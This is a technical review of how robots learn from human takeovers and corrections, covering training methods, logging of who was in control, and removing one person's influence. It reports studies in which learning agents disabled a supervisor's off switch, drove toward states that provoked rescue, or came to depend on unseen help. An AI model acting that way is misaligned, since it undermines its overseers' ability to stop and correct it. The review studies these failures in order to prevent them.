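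But more recordings of the same kind do little to remove a habit that every pilot shares. When Liu and colleagues doubled their recordings from 500 to 1,000, task success rose from 42% to 48%, but lifting after an empty grasp fell only from 82% to 80%. They then went back to 500 recordings, added distracting objects to the wrist-camera images, wrote more detailed instructions, and included relabelled segments of random movement and failed attempts. Task success rose to 84%, and lifting after an empty grasp fell to 24%. At two percentage points per doubling, getting from 80% to 24% with ordinary recordings would take 28 more doublings, or about 270 million times as much data. That extrapolation isn't a literal estimate, but it shows how slowly averaging removes the habit.

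Chavan and colleagues similarly raised success in cluttered scenes from 14% to 64% by pasting lookalike objects into the training images, with no new demonstrations. Large-scale pretraining does not fully solve the problem either, since the pretrained model π0 still did better after Agia and colleagues removed harmful recordings from the data for its final training.

The closest evidence on reinforcement learning comes from Chen and colleagues, who trained their policy further on its own runs. They made actions from successful runs more likely and actions that led to idling in failed runs less likely. The policy itself gained most of the improvement that nudging a stuck robot had produced. So training on results can weaken a habit when the habit causes failures and software can detect it. The method is not full reinforcement learning, though, and its penalty for moving too far from the original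 policy also helps preserve that policy's other habits.

Rewarding only success does little to remove a habit that doesn't cause failures during training. The slow policies in Guo's experiment nearly caught up when they had 100 seconds, so a reward that counted only completed tasks would barely penalize their pace. To correct it, the reward would have to include time. Similarly, a robot that practised only with evenly weighted bins could keep sliding them, and the problem might not appear until a customer's bin was heavier at one end.

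## Taking over from a running policy and training on the corrections

A pilot who takes over from a running policy records the right action in a situation that the policy's own mistakes produced. Ordinary demonstrations contain few such situations, so small errors add up when a policy is trained only on them. To train on takeovers, a developer has to choose who decides when they start and end, which frames to keep, and how closely the policy should copy the pilot.

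### From labelling to taking over

Most current methods descend from DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, in which the person never has to take over at all. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out the procedure:

1. Record demonstrations and train a first policy by behaviour cloning.
2. Run that policy. At every step the expert supplies the action they would have taken, while the robot carries out the policy's action.
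3. Add all the labelled steps to the dataset and retrain on everything collected so far.
4. Repeat, and keep the policy that does best in validation.

In a variant, the robot follows either the expert or the policy at each step, chosen at random, and the probability of following the expert falls from round to round. Training uses the same loss as behaviour cloning and differs only in its data, which now come from states the policy reaches by itself.

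The guarantee for DAgger depends on how costly a single mistake is. With J again the expected total cost of a run and T its number of steps,

J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + uTε + a constant

Here ε is the error on the states that the policies visit, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert acts from then on. If a shirt slips out of the gripper, u is a few steps, but for a dropped glass it is as long as the rest of the task, and the bound is then no better than the quadratic one for plain cloning. The number of rounds needed for the guarantee also grows roughly in proportion to uT. A 400-step task with u near 1 would need something like hundreds of rounds, while the robot studies below used between two and ten.

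DAgger suits an expert that is a computer program. A person steering a car that ignores the steering wheel gets no feedback, and Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that this lowers the quality of the labels. The coin-toss version may be worse, because the constant switching between person and policy feels like a lag in the controls and people tend to overcorrect.

In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the person watches, takes over when the robot gets into trouble, and keeps sole control until they hand it back. Only the frames from these takeovers are added to the dataset, and the policy is retrained to imitate them along with the original demonstrations. Kelly and colleagues tested it on a car weaving between parked cars on a two-lane road, starting with 10,000 labelled steps and running five more rounds of up to 2,000 each. In simulation, the HG-DAgger policy learned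 faster than the DAgger and plain cloning policies to avoid collisions and stay on the road. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the policy had more of the control. The last round of HG-DAgger produced fewer labels than planned because the person seldom needed to take over.

The method fails if the person can't spot danger and react in time. It also doesn't close the imitation gap, because the person can still act on something the policy's sensors miss.

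### What training does with the frames

In most later methods, a person still decides when to take over. Two of them train the policy to copy the person, as earlier methods did, but change how often each kind of frame is sampled during training. These are intervention weighted regression, from Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues' *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020), and Sirius, from *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022). HIL-SERL, RLIF and Physical Intelligence's RECAP use reinforcement learning.

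| Method | Frames used | What training does with them |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Demonstrations and takeovers | Copies them all |
| Intervention weighted regression | The above plus the policy's own driving | Copies them, with sampling balanced between takeovers and the rest |
| Sirius | The same | Copies them, with half the sampling for takeovers, up to half for demonstrations and any remainder for the policy's own driving |
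| HIL-SERL | The same | Seeks task reward |
| RLIF | The policy's runs, including takeovers | Penalizes the states just before a takeover |
| RECAP | Demonstrations, takeovers and the policy's own runs | Gives the policy a score for each action as an extra input |

Weighting matters because takeovers are short. Suppose a dataset has 50,000 frames of demonstrations and 2,000 of corrections. With uniform sampling, corrections make up under 4% of what the policy trains on. If half the samples are drawn from corrections instead, one correction frame counts as much as 25 demonstration frames. This weighting speeds up learning from good corrections, but it also multiplies the effect of bad ones by the same factor.

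Reinforcement learning can use a person's corrections without assuming that they were right. It estimates a value Q(s, a), the total reward the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy, and it shifts the policy towards actions with higher values. HIL-SERL stores the person's actions in the same memory as the robot's own, typically with a reward only for success. A correction helps by leading to that reward, but the robot can still learn a better way to do the task. According to *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), RLIF instead treats the takeover itself as the signal that something went wrong.

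RECAP is the method behind π\*0.6, a version of Physical Intelligence's π0.6. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, describe it as reinforcement learning over the whole vision-language-action model, conditioned on advantage. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than what the policy would usually achieve from the same state:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

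where V(s) is the expected reward from s under the policy's usual behaviour. In advantage conditioning, the policy receives this number, or a label based on it, as an extra input during training. It can therefore train on its own failures without learning to repeat them, because the bad actions carry a low score. When the robot goes to work, the developer sets the input to "high". The price is that every update retrains a very large model.

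Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026), in *I3L*, compared the copying methods under equal conditions. On a simulated strawberry-moving task, the starting policy succeeded 53.2% of the time. Four rounds of 25 corrected runs raised success to 92.8% with HG-DAgger and 78.8% with Sirius, but copying every frame, including the policy's own failures, lowered it to 10.8%. On a second task, opening a fridge and picking up a radio, success was 90.0% with HG-DAgger, 88.0% with copying every frame, and 71.6% with Sirius. The bad frames may have done less damage on the second task because it used a pretrained vision-language-action model, while the first used a small diffusion policy.

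Updating the policy between rounds also helped. When Ai and colleagues instead collected all 100 corrected runs with the original policy, HG-DAgger scored 3.6 points lower on the strawberry task and 10 points lower on the fridge task. After each update, the policy fails in new places, which can only be found by running it again.

These results favour the simplest method, but in the two simulated tasks a person chose only when to intervene. A script with access to the simulator's internal state planned the corrective movements, probably better than most pilots could. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested synthetic corrections of varying quality and found that HG-DAgger was competitive when the corrector was perfect but clearly behind their own method when it was not.

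### When people step in, and how well they do

In a November 2026 study of what real corrections are like, Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded eight people, all familiar with teleoperation, supervising a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks. Over 24 runs, people controlled the arm for about 40,000 of roughly 200,000 time steps.

Earlier simulated supervisors often took over when the robot's current action was bad. In the recordings, the robot's action was about as good at the moment of a takeover as at any other time. Progress over the preceding steps was a better guide. If V\*(s) is the estimated value of a state under a well-trained reference policy, people tended to step in when

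V\*(sₜ) − V\*(sₜ₋ₖ)

was close to zero or negative, meaning that the robot had got no nearer to finishing over the last k steps. A model built on this rule found 61% of the intervention steps in held-out data, compared with 45% for a model based on the current action. However, only 17.5% of the steps it flagged were real interventions, so stalled progress explains just part of the timing.

If people wait for the robot to stall before taking over, the takeover usually begins after the frame in which the robot went wrong. A gripper may have closed a centimetre off target seconds earlier, for example. HG-DAgger discards the frames before the takeover. RLIF penalizes the actions just before the takeover, which may be only the unsuccessful pushing that followed the mistake.

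The corrections were also worse than the same kind of people's demonstrations. Teegavarapu and colleagues scored each action as

n(s, a) / n(s, a\*)

where n(s, a) is the estimated number of steps to the goal after taking action a, and a\* is the best action. A perfect action scores 1. Demonstrations averaged 1.91 and corrections 3.16. If the best action would leave 20 steps to go, a score of 3.16 means about 63. Depending on the participant, the person's action had a higher estimated value than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, and 30% of all takeovers ended further from the goal than they started.

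Some of this may be less bad than it sounds. A pilot can have a good reason to move further from the goal, such as backing the gripper away from a jammed peg. The scores also come from a learned estimate, which may undervalue strategies the reference policy never used.

In the same states, the robot's final policy often preferred different actions from those the person had chosen, although both succeeded about 70% to 80% of the time. A person might grasp an object from the left while the policy was learning to grasp it from the right, because the person sees only what the policy does in one situation and can't know its general approach. Copying such a correction teaches the robot a second method that it doesn't need, and it may then hesitate between the two.

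### Why Q-OIL keeps its bonus away from the mistake

Q-OIL, the method that Teegavarapu and colleagues built on these findings, treats a correction as a hint about where to explore. Each step under human control earns a small bonus b on top of the task reward. The difficulty is that reinforcement learning passes value backwards. The usual training target for a state-action pair is

reward + γ · Q(next state, next action)

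with γ slightly below 1. If the first step of a takeover is worth b more, the step before it becomes worth γb more, the one before that γ²b more, and so on. Those earlier steps are the ones in which the robot stalled and provoked the takeover.

With b = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and a takeover of 50 steps, the bonuses add up to about 3.95, while finishing the task might earn a reward of 1. A robot that maximized this total would learn to get stuck and wait for help.

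Q-OIL avoids this with two value estimates, or critics. The task critic learns from the task reward alone. The optimistic critic adds the bonus for the current step but takes the value of everything afterwards from the task critic:

target for the optimistic critic = reward + bonus + γ · Q_task(next state, next action)

For the last step before a takeover, the bonus is zero and Q_task contains no bonuses, so no bonus propagates back to earlier steps. The policy is trained to follow the optimistic critic and, more weakly, to copy the corrections. As takeovers become rare, steps with a bonus make up a shrinking share of the data and the two critics converge.

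With a single critic instead, success fell as the bonus grew. The separation isn't perfect, because raising a neural network's estimate for one state also raises it for similar states, and a stalled robot looks much the same just before and just after the takeover.

On a physical two-armed robot, Q-OIL completed a bag-packing task in 50% of 30 runs, while a baseline that combined copying and reinforcement learning never did. Q-OIL needed 17 takeovers during training, compared with the baseline's 36. On a pouring task it succeeded in 70% of ten runs, compared with 30% for the baseline. In a separate test, four people supervised six learning methods on two simulated tasks. HIL-SERL's method and RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 to 12,000 steps allowed. That is a small number of steps for reinforcement learning, so HIL-SERL's main drawback here may be that it needs more of a person's time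 than most companies would want to pay for.

### Where a correction should begin and end

A takeover has no clear start or end in the log. On one of the robots in I3L, commands blend from the policy's to the person's over two seconds, so the first part of a correction mixes both. After the person lets go, the system keeps human control for another 0.3 to 0.5 seconds in case the release was accidental. Developers also have to choose which part of the correction to train the policy on.

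In *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the pilot first returns the robot to a position covered by its demonstrations (the recovery) and then completes the current step of the task from there (the correction). An overlay on the camera view shows where the grippers spent most of their time in the original demonstrations, so the pilot can see which positions are familiar. Recovering is easier to learn than finishing a step such as getting a collar onto a hanger, because many restart positions are acceptable but few ways of finishing are. If the robot can retry, and each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.5, three attempts give 87.5%.

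RaC's second rule ends the episode as soon as the correction is over. If the run continued, the next step of the task would start from an arrangement that the policy and the pilot had produced together, and any corrections there would take up the pilot's time on situations that the policy alone might never reach. Training applies an ordinary imitation loss to the human frames from corrected runs and to any complete runs in which the policy needed no help.

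With five hours of data, Hu and colleagues' robot hung a shirt on a hanger in 78.3% of 60 trials. An earlier system, ALOHA Unleashed, reached 75.0% on a similar task with about 89 hours. The eighteenfold difference in data is only a rough guide because the robots and set-ups differed, but Hu and colleagues' method, RaC, also did better than HG-DAgger on their own robots. In a simulated assembly task, ending the episode worked better than letting it continue.

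A company can't abandon a customer's laundry halfway through a load to follow this rule, but it could get some of the same effect by training only on the first takeover in each run.

Takeovers can also start earlier. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, give the pilot a headset that draws the policy's next 1.5 seconds of movement in the air above the table. The pilot takes over when the drawn path looks wrong. Meanwhile the policy keeps predicting, and the system pairs each rejected prediction with what the robot actually did next. Training then lowers

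−log σ( β [ ℓ(rejected) − ℓ(executed) ] )

where ℓ is the usual imitation loss, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how sharply the two compete. The loss is small when the policy finds the executed movement more natural than the rejected one.

The researchers report average success of 70.3% for a diffusion policy trained this way, compared with 44.0% for HG-DAgger without the preview. The two setups differ in both timing and training method. The researchers also varied each factor separately, with five corrected episodes per condition. The averages below cover four tasks with 25 runs each.

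| Corrected episodes | Copying (HG-DAgger) | Preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Five without preview | 37% | 31% |
| Five with preview | 40% | 54% |
| Three without, two with | 52% | 12% |

Early takeovers barely improved a policy that simply copied them. Mixing early and late takeovers brought copying to within two points of the best result but ruined preference training. A developer who adopts the headset halfway through data collection would need to check for this problem.

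Policies trained on late takeovers also made more recovery movements when nothing had gone wrong, roughly ten times as many by Jiang and colleagues' estimate. The researchers counted these movements only in successful runs, so the result doesn't show which policy handles a real failure better. It therefore may not count against RaC, which records recoveries on purpose. The good result for copying from mixed data suggests that training on some recoveries helps a policy.

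A pilot who has taken over may keep control for longer than necessary. *AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) uses software to switch control both to the pilot and back to the policy. The software compares the camera images and the policy's proposed movement with the runs in the training data, and calls the pilot after two poor matches in a row. The policy keeps proposing movements while the pilot works, and the software returns control after two good matches in a row. The recording therefore ends before the stretch that the policy could have managed itself, so nobody has to trim it afterwards.

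Across seven real two-armed tasks, two rounds of this method raised average success from 30.9% to 80.0% with 123 seconds of human control per task. When people decided both when to take control and when to hand it back, success reached 68.6% with 180 seconds. Ten additional full demonstrations per task took about 466 seconds and led to 56.0% success. These times exclude the minutes a person spends waiting to be called.

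Tang and Zhi attribute part of the advantage to the missing tail, which would otherwise dilute the useful frames. Their experiment can't separate this effect from the effect of the software choosing when to start. Cutting the tails from the manual recordings and retraining would have tested their explanation. RaC also gives some evidence against it, since its pilots finish the whole step before returning control, including any part the policy could have done.

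### Whether the takeovers become rarer

If training on corrections works, people should need to make fewer of them. Ai and colleagues had three operators with different amounts of experience each train a robot arm to hang mugs, over three rounds of 25 runs. The table shows the cumulative share of time under human control, counted from the start of the experiment.

| Operator | After round 1 | After round 3 |
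|---|---|---|
| First | 16.1% | 11.8% |
| Second | 34.6% | 19.9% |
| Third | 16.4% | 14.7% |

The later figures understate the improvement because they include the first round. If all rounds were equally long, the second operator's share averaged about 12.6% in rounds 2 and 3, close to a third of its initial value. The third operator's share fell much less, from 16.4% to 13.9%. Three operators are too few to explain the difference. A takeover share can also fall because the operator has become more patient with a slow robot.

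The wider results make it unlikely that this is the main explanation. Across eight tasks, four rounds of corrections cut the time each run spent under human control by 72% and raised success without any help from 25.6% to 93.9%. The same number of additional demonstrations raised success only to 58.3%. *ARMADA* (2025) reports a similar trend for a system that detects failures by itself. Its intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points after two rounds of further training, compared with 8.8 for Sirius, though ARMADA's rate started higher because the system also rewinds the robot. In I3L the operators still watched every run in full, so their working time fell by much less than their time at the controls.

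### Correcting a policy without retraining it

All the copying methods so far retrain the policy after each round, which can take too long for a robot at a customer's site. An alternative is to freeze the large policy and train a small module that adjusts its output. If a_b is the action of the frozen base policy and Δ the module's correction, the robot carries out

a = a_b + Δ

During a takeover the operator's action a_h replaces a_b, so the natural training label for the module is the difference, a_h − a_b.

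It seems sensible to show the module the action it is supposed to correct. In November 2026 Guo, Dong and colleagues proved that this defeats the purpose. If a_b is among the module's inputs, training the module is the same problem as training a new policy to clone the operator from scratch. Let o stand for the module's other inputs, such as the images. The proof is short:

1. On any frame, the module's error is its output minus the label: Δ(a_b, o) − (a_h − a_b).
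2. Rearranged, this is [a_b + Δ(a_b, o)] − a_h.
3. Call the part in square brackets f(a_b, o). It depends only on the module's inputs, because a_b is one of them. The error is now f(a_b, o) − a_h, which is the error of a policy f that tries to predict the operator's action directly.
4. The reverse also works. For any such policy f, the module Δ = f − a_b uses the same inputs and has the same error on every frame.
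5. Modules and cloning policies therefore form matching pairs with equal losses. The lowest possible loss is the same for both problems, and the best module is the best clone minus a_b.

In practice, the module can easily learn to cancel the base action by copying it with the sign reversed. It must then produce the operator's whole movement from the images, in the situations where the much larger base policy failed. This is hard for a small network with only a few takeovers to learn from. The researchers call this a case of causal confusion, because the module ties its correction to the base action rather than to what the operator saw.

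Their remedy is to hide the base action and give the module only the size of the intended step, along with the images and joint readings. The theorem doesn't quite prove that this helps, because it allows the module to be any function, including one that infers the base action from the images and returns to the same shortcut. The remedy relies on the module being a small network, which can copy an input but can't imitate a model with billions of parameters. The equivalence also holds only for the plain loss. The researchers' training adds a penalty on large corrections, which would favour staying close to the base policy even if the module could see the base action.

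In a simulated task of placing a soft thermal pad, the base policy succeeded 57.5% of the time. Adding the module raised the success rate to 95.0%, but when the module also received the base action as an input, the rate was 40.0%. In that setup, the gripper often hovered over the target, making small movements until time ran out. Ai and colleagues had also tried giving a module the base policy's actions. Its success rates on their two simulated tasks were 19.6% and 46.8%, compared with 39.6% and 53.2% for the uncorrected policies. They suggested that some of the corrections were too large to learn.

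Operators often move more cautiously during a correction than the policy would, and training on the plain label teaches the policy to move slowly too. Guo, Dong and colleagues therefore also adjust the label, taking the path from the operator and the length of each step from the base policy. Without this adjustment, success on the pad task was 77.5%.

The complete method was tested on a real arm that plugs USB, two-pin and three-pin connectors into a power strip, with ten trials for each connector type. The base policy, π0.5, used five hours of demonstrations, and each correction method then added two hours of human data.

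| Method | USB | Two-pin | Three-pin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 0% | 10% | 20% | 10.0% |
| With HG-DAgger | 10% | 10% | 40% | 20.0% |
| HIL-SERL | 0% | 10% | 0% | 3.3% |
| With the correction module | 40% | 50% | 70% | 53.3% |

The module raised the robot's successes from 3 in 30 attempts to 16, while HG-DAgger reached 6. Even with so few trials, the module's lead is unlikely to be due to chance. The experiment didn't include a module that took the base action as input, so it supports the method as a whole more than the theorem. With the module, the robot still missed the socket in 14 of 30 attempts, so it still needs somebody nearby.

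The same approach can work for a model that only its developer can retrain. When GPT-6 Astra controlled a simulated arm, the researchers followed each takeover by adding to the model's next prompt what it had intended, where the operator took over and where they handed back control. After two or three takeovers for the same kind of failure, that failure mostly stopped. The success rate for putting a mug in a microwave rose from 94.8% to 99.6%. Because the corrections are only text in the prompt, they can't help with movements that need continuous fine adjustment.

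## Logging who was in control, and what unmarked help does to training

Training on takeovers depends on a log that shows when a person was in control, but a lot of human help is not marked in the log. Unmarked help is help that the log records as the robot's own work. A remote operator may nudge the arm while the log still lists the policy as the controller. Someone standing beside the robot may push a jammed part free off camera, turn an object to an easier angle, or restart a run after a bad grasp and keep only the second try.

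It can affect training in two ways. The policy may copy the helper's actions, or it may learn to rely on being rescued.

A robot can learn to copy help only if the help was recorded as an action, so it mainly copies remote nudges. This can be useful, and HG-DAgger copies corrections on purpose. But if the nudges aren't marked, the developer can't decide how much weight to give them. Sirius, the method in *Robot Learning on the Job*, sorts its data into demonstrations, the robot's own actions, interventions, and the moments just before an intervention, which it treats as lower quality. If nobody marks the interventions, the mistake and its repair both look like ordinary robot actions. When someone reaches in off camera to free a stuck part, there is no recorded action to copy, but the images show the part coming loose while the arm pushes. A model that also predicts images could learn from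 this that jammed parts come loose on their own.

A robot learns to rely on human rescues only if its training depends on results. Plain behaviour cloning on every run gives no extra weight to a risky movement that is followed by a rescue. That changes once the developer keeps only successful runs or uses reinforcement learning.

### A robot with two routes

Suppose a robot can carry a part to a machine by two routes. Route A is fast but jams in 30% of runs, and an unseen helper always clears the jam. Route B is slower and fails in 5% of runs, with nobody helping.

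| | Success in the log | Success alone |
|---|---|---|
| Route A | 100% | 70% |
| Route B | 95% | 95% |

A reinforcement learner with a reward of 1 for success would value route A at 1.00 and route B at 0.95, and would choose A every time. Any reward for speed would widen the gap. Without the helper, it would fail 300 of 1,000 jobs on route A, compared with 50 on route B.

Cloning only the successful runs also shifts the policy toward route A, but more slowly. Suppose the policy starts by taking each route half the time, and each update trains it to match the mix of routes among the last round's successes. After ten rounds it takes route A 63% of the time. The robot looks slightly better to the developer because logged success has risen from 97.5% to 98.1%, but success without help has fallen from 82.5% to 79.4%.

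If the log marks the rescues and the developer counts them as failures, the same ten rounds cut route A to about 5% of runs and raise unaided success to 94%. The developer can instead subtract a penalty c for each rescue, which makes route A worth 1 − 0.3c. Route B scores higher whenever c is more than one-sixth of the value of a finished job. A company that will always have a cheap helper nearby might reasonably keep route A, but it needs rescues marked in the log to make that choice.

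Only runs without a helper can show how often the robot succeeds on its own. Some helpers step in when the robot would have freed itself, so counting every marked rescue as a failure can make the robot look worse than it is.

Training also has to use the marks that show who was in control. HIL-SERL stores a person's takeovers, but it passes the reward for success back through the whole run. With a discount of 0.99 per step, an action 50 steps before the end is credited with about 0.61 of the reward, whether it helped or caused a jam. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, tested a remedy, PACT, on a real arm. A small model trained on demonstrations estimates task progress and finds where progress reversed before a takeover. PACT then lowers the value of the actions in that stretch if the current value estimates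 rank the robot's action above the person's.

Across five tasks, average success rose from 58.0% with HIL-SERL to 82.5% with PACT, and the share of training steps under human control fell from 47.1% to 32.3%. One assembly task, where success rose from 10.0% to 62.5%, accounted for over 40% of the gain in success. PACT also trains the policy directly towards the person's corrections, so the change in how it assigns credit may not explain all of the improvement.

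*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attaches a 0 or 1 to every step to show whether a person was in control. It lowers the value of up to ten robot actions before each intervention. Ten actions take one second at the robot's control rate, which may be too short to reach back to the original mistake. Operators also mark states from which the robot can't recover, and training assigns only penalties to everything after such a state. The method reached 91.7% to 100% success on five real tasks.

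### Which algorithms adapt to interference

In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) work out how learning algorithms respond when somebody changes their actions. They extend the usual model of reinforcement learning with the probability that the robot executes action a in state s when its policy is π. This equals the policy's probability of choosing a unless a helper interferes, in which case it can take any value.

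Q-learning updates its estimate for an executed action towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum covers every action a′ the robot could take there. What a helper would do in s′ doesn't enter the formula. Q-learning therefore converges on the policy that would be best if nobody interfered. Sarsa, a related algorithm, replaces the maximum with the value of one particular next action, and the result depends on which action that is.

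| Algorithm | What it uses to judge the future | Response to interference |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best available next action | Ignores it |
| Virtual Sarsa | A next action drawn from the policy | Ignores it |
| Empirical Sarsa | The next action actually executed | Adapts to interference in later steps, but not the current one |
| Evolution strategies | Only the total reward of whole runs | Adapts fully |

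Adapting isn't always good. In one small simulated world, empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies learned to disable a supervisor's off switch, while Q-learning and virtual Sarsa did not. In another, a bottle of whisky gave a small reward but made later actions partly random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa chose the whisky because they ignored its effect on their actions.

These results assume that the log stores the executed action. If it stores the action the policy proposed, the interference appears to be part of the environment, and even Q-learning adapts to it. Langlois and Everitt suggest using this on purpose in the whisky case.

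Unmarked help could do harm on route A. Suppose the policy pushes against a jam and a remote helper backs the arm off instead. If the log stores "back off", Q-learning can pick up that backing off clears jams, and the robot may learn to do it alone. If the log stores "push", the data contain a push followed by success, and the robot learns to keep pushing. When the helper steps in by hand, there is no substitute robot action to log. Unless somebody records the rescue separately, it then looks like something that happened in the environment without help.

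The convergence proof for Q-learning also requires the robot to try every action in every state repeatedly. A helper who always steps in at a jam prevents this, because the log has no data on what happens if the robot keeps pushing.

### Evidence that robots come to depend on help

The clearest experiments come from simulated driving. In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) had a person with a steering wheel supervise a learning car for about 50 minutes. The person drove for roughly 8,300 of 30,000 steps. Training penalized the car for provoking a takeover, and the car afterwards reached its destination in 83% of test drives without the person. When the researchers removed that penalty, the car learned to head straight for the edge of the road, which had made the person take over during training, and it never reached its destination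 when driving alone.

That comparison used one person and one training run. Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, had already found the same effect using a program as the rescuer and five runs per condition. When the trained system drove without the rescuer, its success rate was 85% if interventions had been limited during training and zero if they had not.

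Both methods label the rescuer's actions in the log and compute future value from the learner's own policy, as virtual Sarsa does. In theory, the prospect of rescue should therefore not affect the values they learn. It does, probably because both methods add a term that raises the value of the rescuer's actions during takeovers. States that provoke a takeover then become attractive in themselves, an effect similar to that of the bonus that Teegavarapu and colleagues keep away from the steps before a takeover. These experiments show that robots can learn to depend on marked help too, if the training rewards it.

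The obvious remedy, a fixed penalty for every takeover, also failed. The car learned to stay at its starting point. Li and colleagues blame the delay between a fault and the person's reaction, which can put the penalty on an action that was already correcting the problem. They instead charge

1 − cos(angle between the car's action and the person's)

at the first step of a takeover, so the car pays little if it was already doing what the person wanted. *HAIM-DRL* (2024), a later driving method, uses a similar cost for the same reason.

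Automatic safety filters, which replace dangerous commands with safe ones, raise the same problem even when no person intervenes. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, warn that a drone trained with a filter may perform badly without it. They keep the filter on after training, so the dependence does no harm, and they penalize the policy by the squared size of each correction. *Learn With Imagination* (2023) deals with policies whose filter will be removed, and counts the violations that would have happened without it. A survey, *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), lists what training can use: the proposed action, the proposed action with a penalty, the safe action that replaced it, or both the penalized proposed action and the safe action. Logging only one action rules out some of these options.

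No company seems to have published a case of a deployed robot learning to depend on unmarked help. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because a company that doesn't mark help would have trouble noticing. There is better evidence that robots can learn from marked help without coming to depend on it. In *ARMADA* and several other robot-arm studies, people had to intervene less after each round of training on logged interventions.

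### Removing one person's influence

Once a log records who helped the robot, a company may want to undo what one of those people taught it, because the corrections were bad or the person withdrew consent. Earlier work mostly studies removing data from a fixed dataset. In *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics* (2026), for example, 30 of 130 demonstrations teach the robot to release an object in the wrong place, and the task is to remove their effect. The effect of corrections is harder to remove because each person corrects a robot that other people have already changed.

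Pathak and Krishna (2026) studied this in *Who Taught the Robot That?* using scripted users and two simulated tasks: delivering an object through one of two gaps in a wall, and placing an object on a shelf with a three-jointed arm. They first trained a base policy on 200 demonstrations. Three users then took turns supervising it for four sessions each, with ten attempts at the task per session. After every session, they trained the policy on a mix of 50% new corrections, 25% older corrections and 25% original demonstrations.

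The goal of removal was to produce the robot that would exist if the person had never taken part. Pathak and Krishna could build that robot by rerunning the whole experiment without that user, which a company with real people can't do. They measured how differently two policies act in the same 1,000 states, and compared that difference with the variation between training runs that differ only in their random seeds.

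The results depend on how people correct the robot. Some users took over completely. Others only nudged it, so that the recorded action was

a = (1 − α) · robot's action + α · user's preferred action

Suppose Ann has taught a robot to steer 10 degrees left, and Ben wants it to go straight. With α = 0.3, the blended command is 7 degrees left, and the log stores that as Ben's correction. If the company deletes Ann's data and retrains, Ben's data still teach the robot to steer left. Without Ann's data, the robot might have gone straight, and Ben would have had nothing to correct.

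| Removal method | After takeovers | After nudges (α = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain once on everyone else's corrections | 1.30 times the noise on the delivery task | No better than doing nothing on the delivery task |
| Replay the other sessions in their original order | 0.91 and 0.90 times the noise on the two tasks | 1.50 and 1.69 times the noise |
| Train the policy to fit the person's corrections worse | Arm's success falls from 76% to 54% | – |
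| Give each user an add-on network and delete one | Arm's success falls to 2% | – |

A value near 1 is the best that can be expected of any method, so ordered replay works for takeovers. Retraining in one pass seems to fail mainly because it loses the order of the sessions. To check this, Pathak and Krishna had every user correct the original base policy, so that no user's corrections could depend on another's. On the delivery task, the error from retraining was still exactly 1.30. On the arm, it fell by 26%, so dependence between users mattered somewhat there. Shuffling the sessions before replay also made the result worse.

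For nudges of 20% to 60%, even ordered replay left the robot further from the target than noise would explain. Rebuilding each nudge around the replayed robot's action did worse than plain replay. Even rebuilding the nudges using each user's true preference barely reduced the distance, because the removed person had also changed which situations the other users saw.

A company might remove a harmful user and simply keep training. On the delivery task, the robot's learned preference for that user's gap fell from 66 percentage points above the target to 10 after eight more rounds, then stayed there because the user's old corrections were still in the training data. Deleting those corrections reduced it to 1 point. In those runs, all the remaining users preferred the other gap. When the remaining users disagreed about which gap to use, the preference faded completely even with the old corrections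 left in.

The log was less useful for assigning blame. When one of three users was clearly harmful, replaying the training without each user in turn identified the harmful user in 85% to 95% of runs. But with six users who had random preferences, the same method ranked users in an order that had a correlation of only 0.25 with their true influence, about the same as counting corrections (0.24).

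These are small effects in small neural networks. The robot that had learned from everyone was only 1.0 to 1.75 times the noise away from the target, and real people are less consistent than scripts. Still, an unmarked nudge is clearly the worst case for removal, because the log records neither who helped nor what the robot would have done.

### A log that shows who acted

An outsider who wants to reconstruct a run needs at least these fields.

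| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Control source | At every time step: policy, person, safety filter, or a blend and its proportions |
| Commands | Both the action the policy proposed and the action the robot executed |
| Operator | A code for each person who helped, including people on site |
| Reason | What went wrong, who asked for help, and whether the robot could still have recovered |
| Delay | When trouble began, when the person took over and let go, and the network lag |
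| Physical help and resets | Every touch of the robot or its objects, and every restart, with abandoned attempts kept |
| Software version | The policy, code and dataset in use, plus the order and random seeds of training updates |

For a jam on route A, the log might show that policy version 12 stalled at 14 seconds, and that operator 7 took over at 17 seconds because of the jam, backed the arm off, and released control at 23 seconds. The result would be logged as "completed with help". If a person on site had cleared the jam by hand, the control source would still be "policy" throughout, and only the physical-help field would show that someone had helped.

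The logged fields take up too little storage to justify leaving any out. At 50 steps a second, an hour contains 180,000 steps. Recording two commands for 14 joints at each step, at four bytes per value, plus one byte for the control source, takes about 20 megabytes an hour, far less than the video.

The logged control source shows who was in command, which can differ from who needed to be, because pilots may hand back control late, as Tang and Zhi note. Logging the actions the policy proposes during a takeover helps an outsider judge how much of the takeover was necessary.

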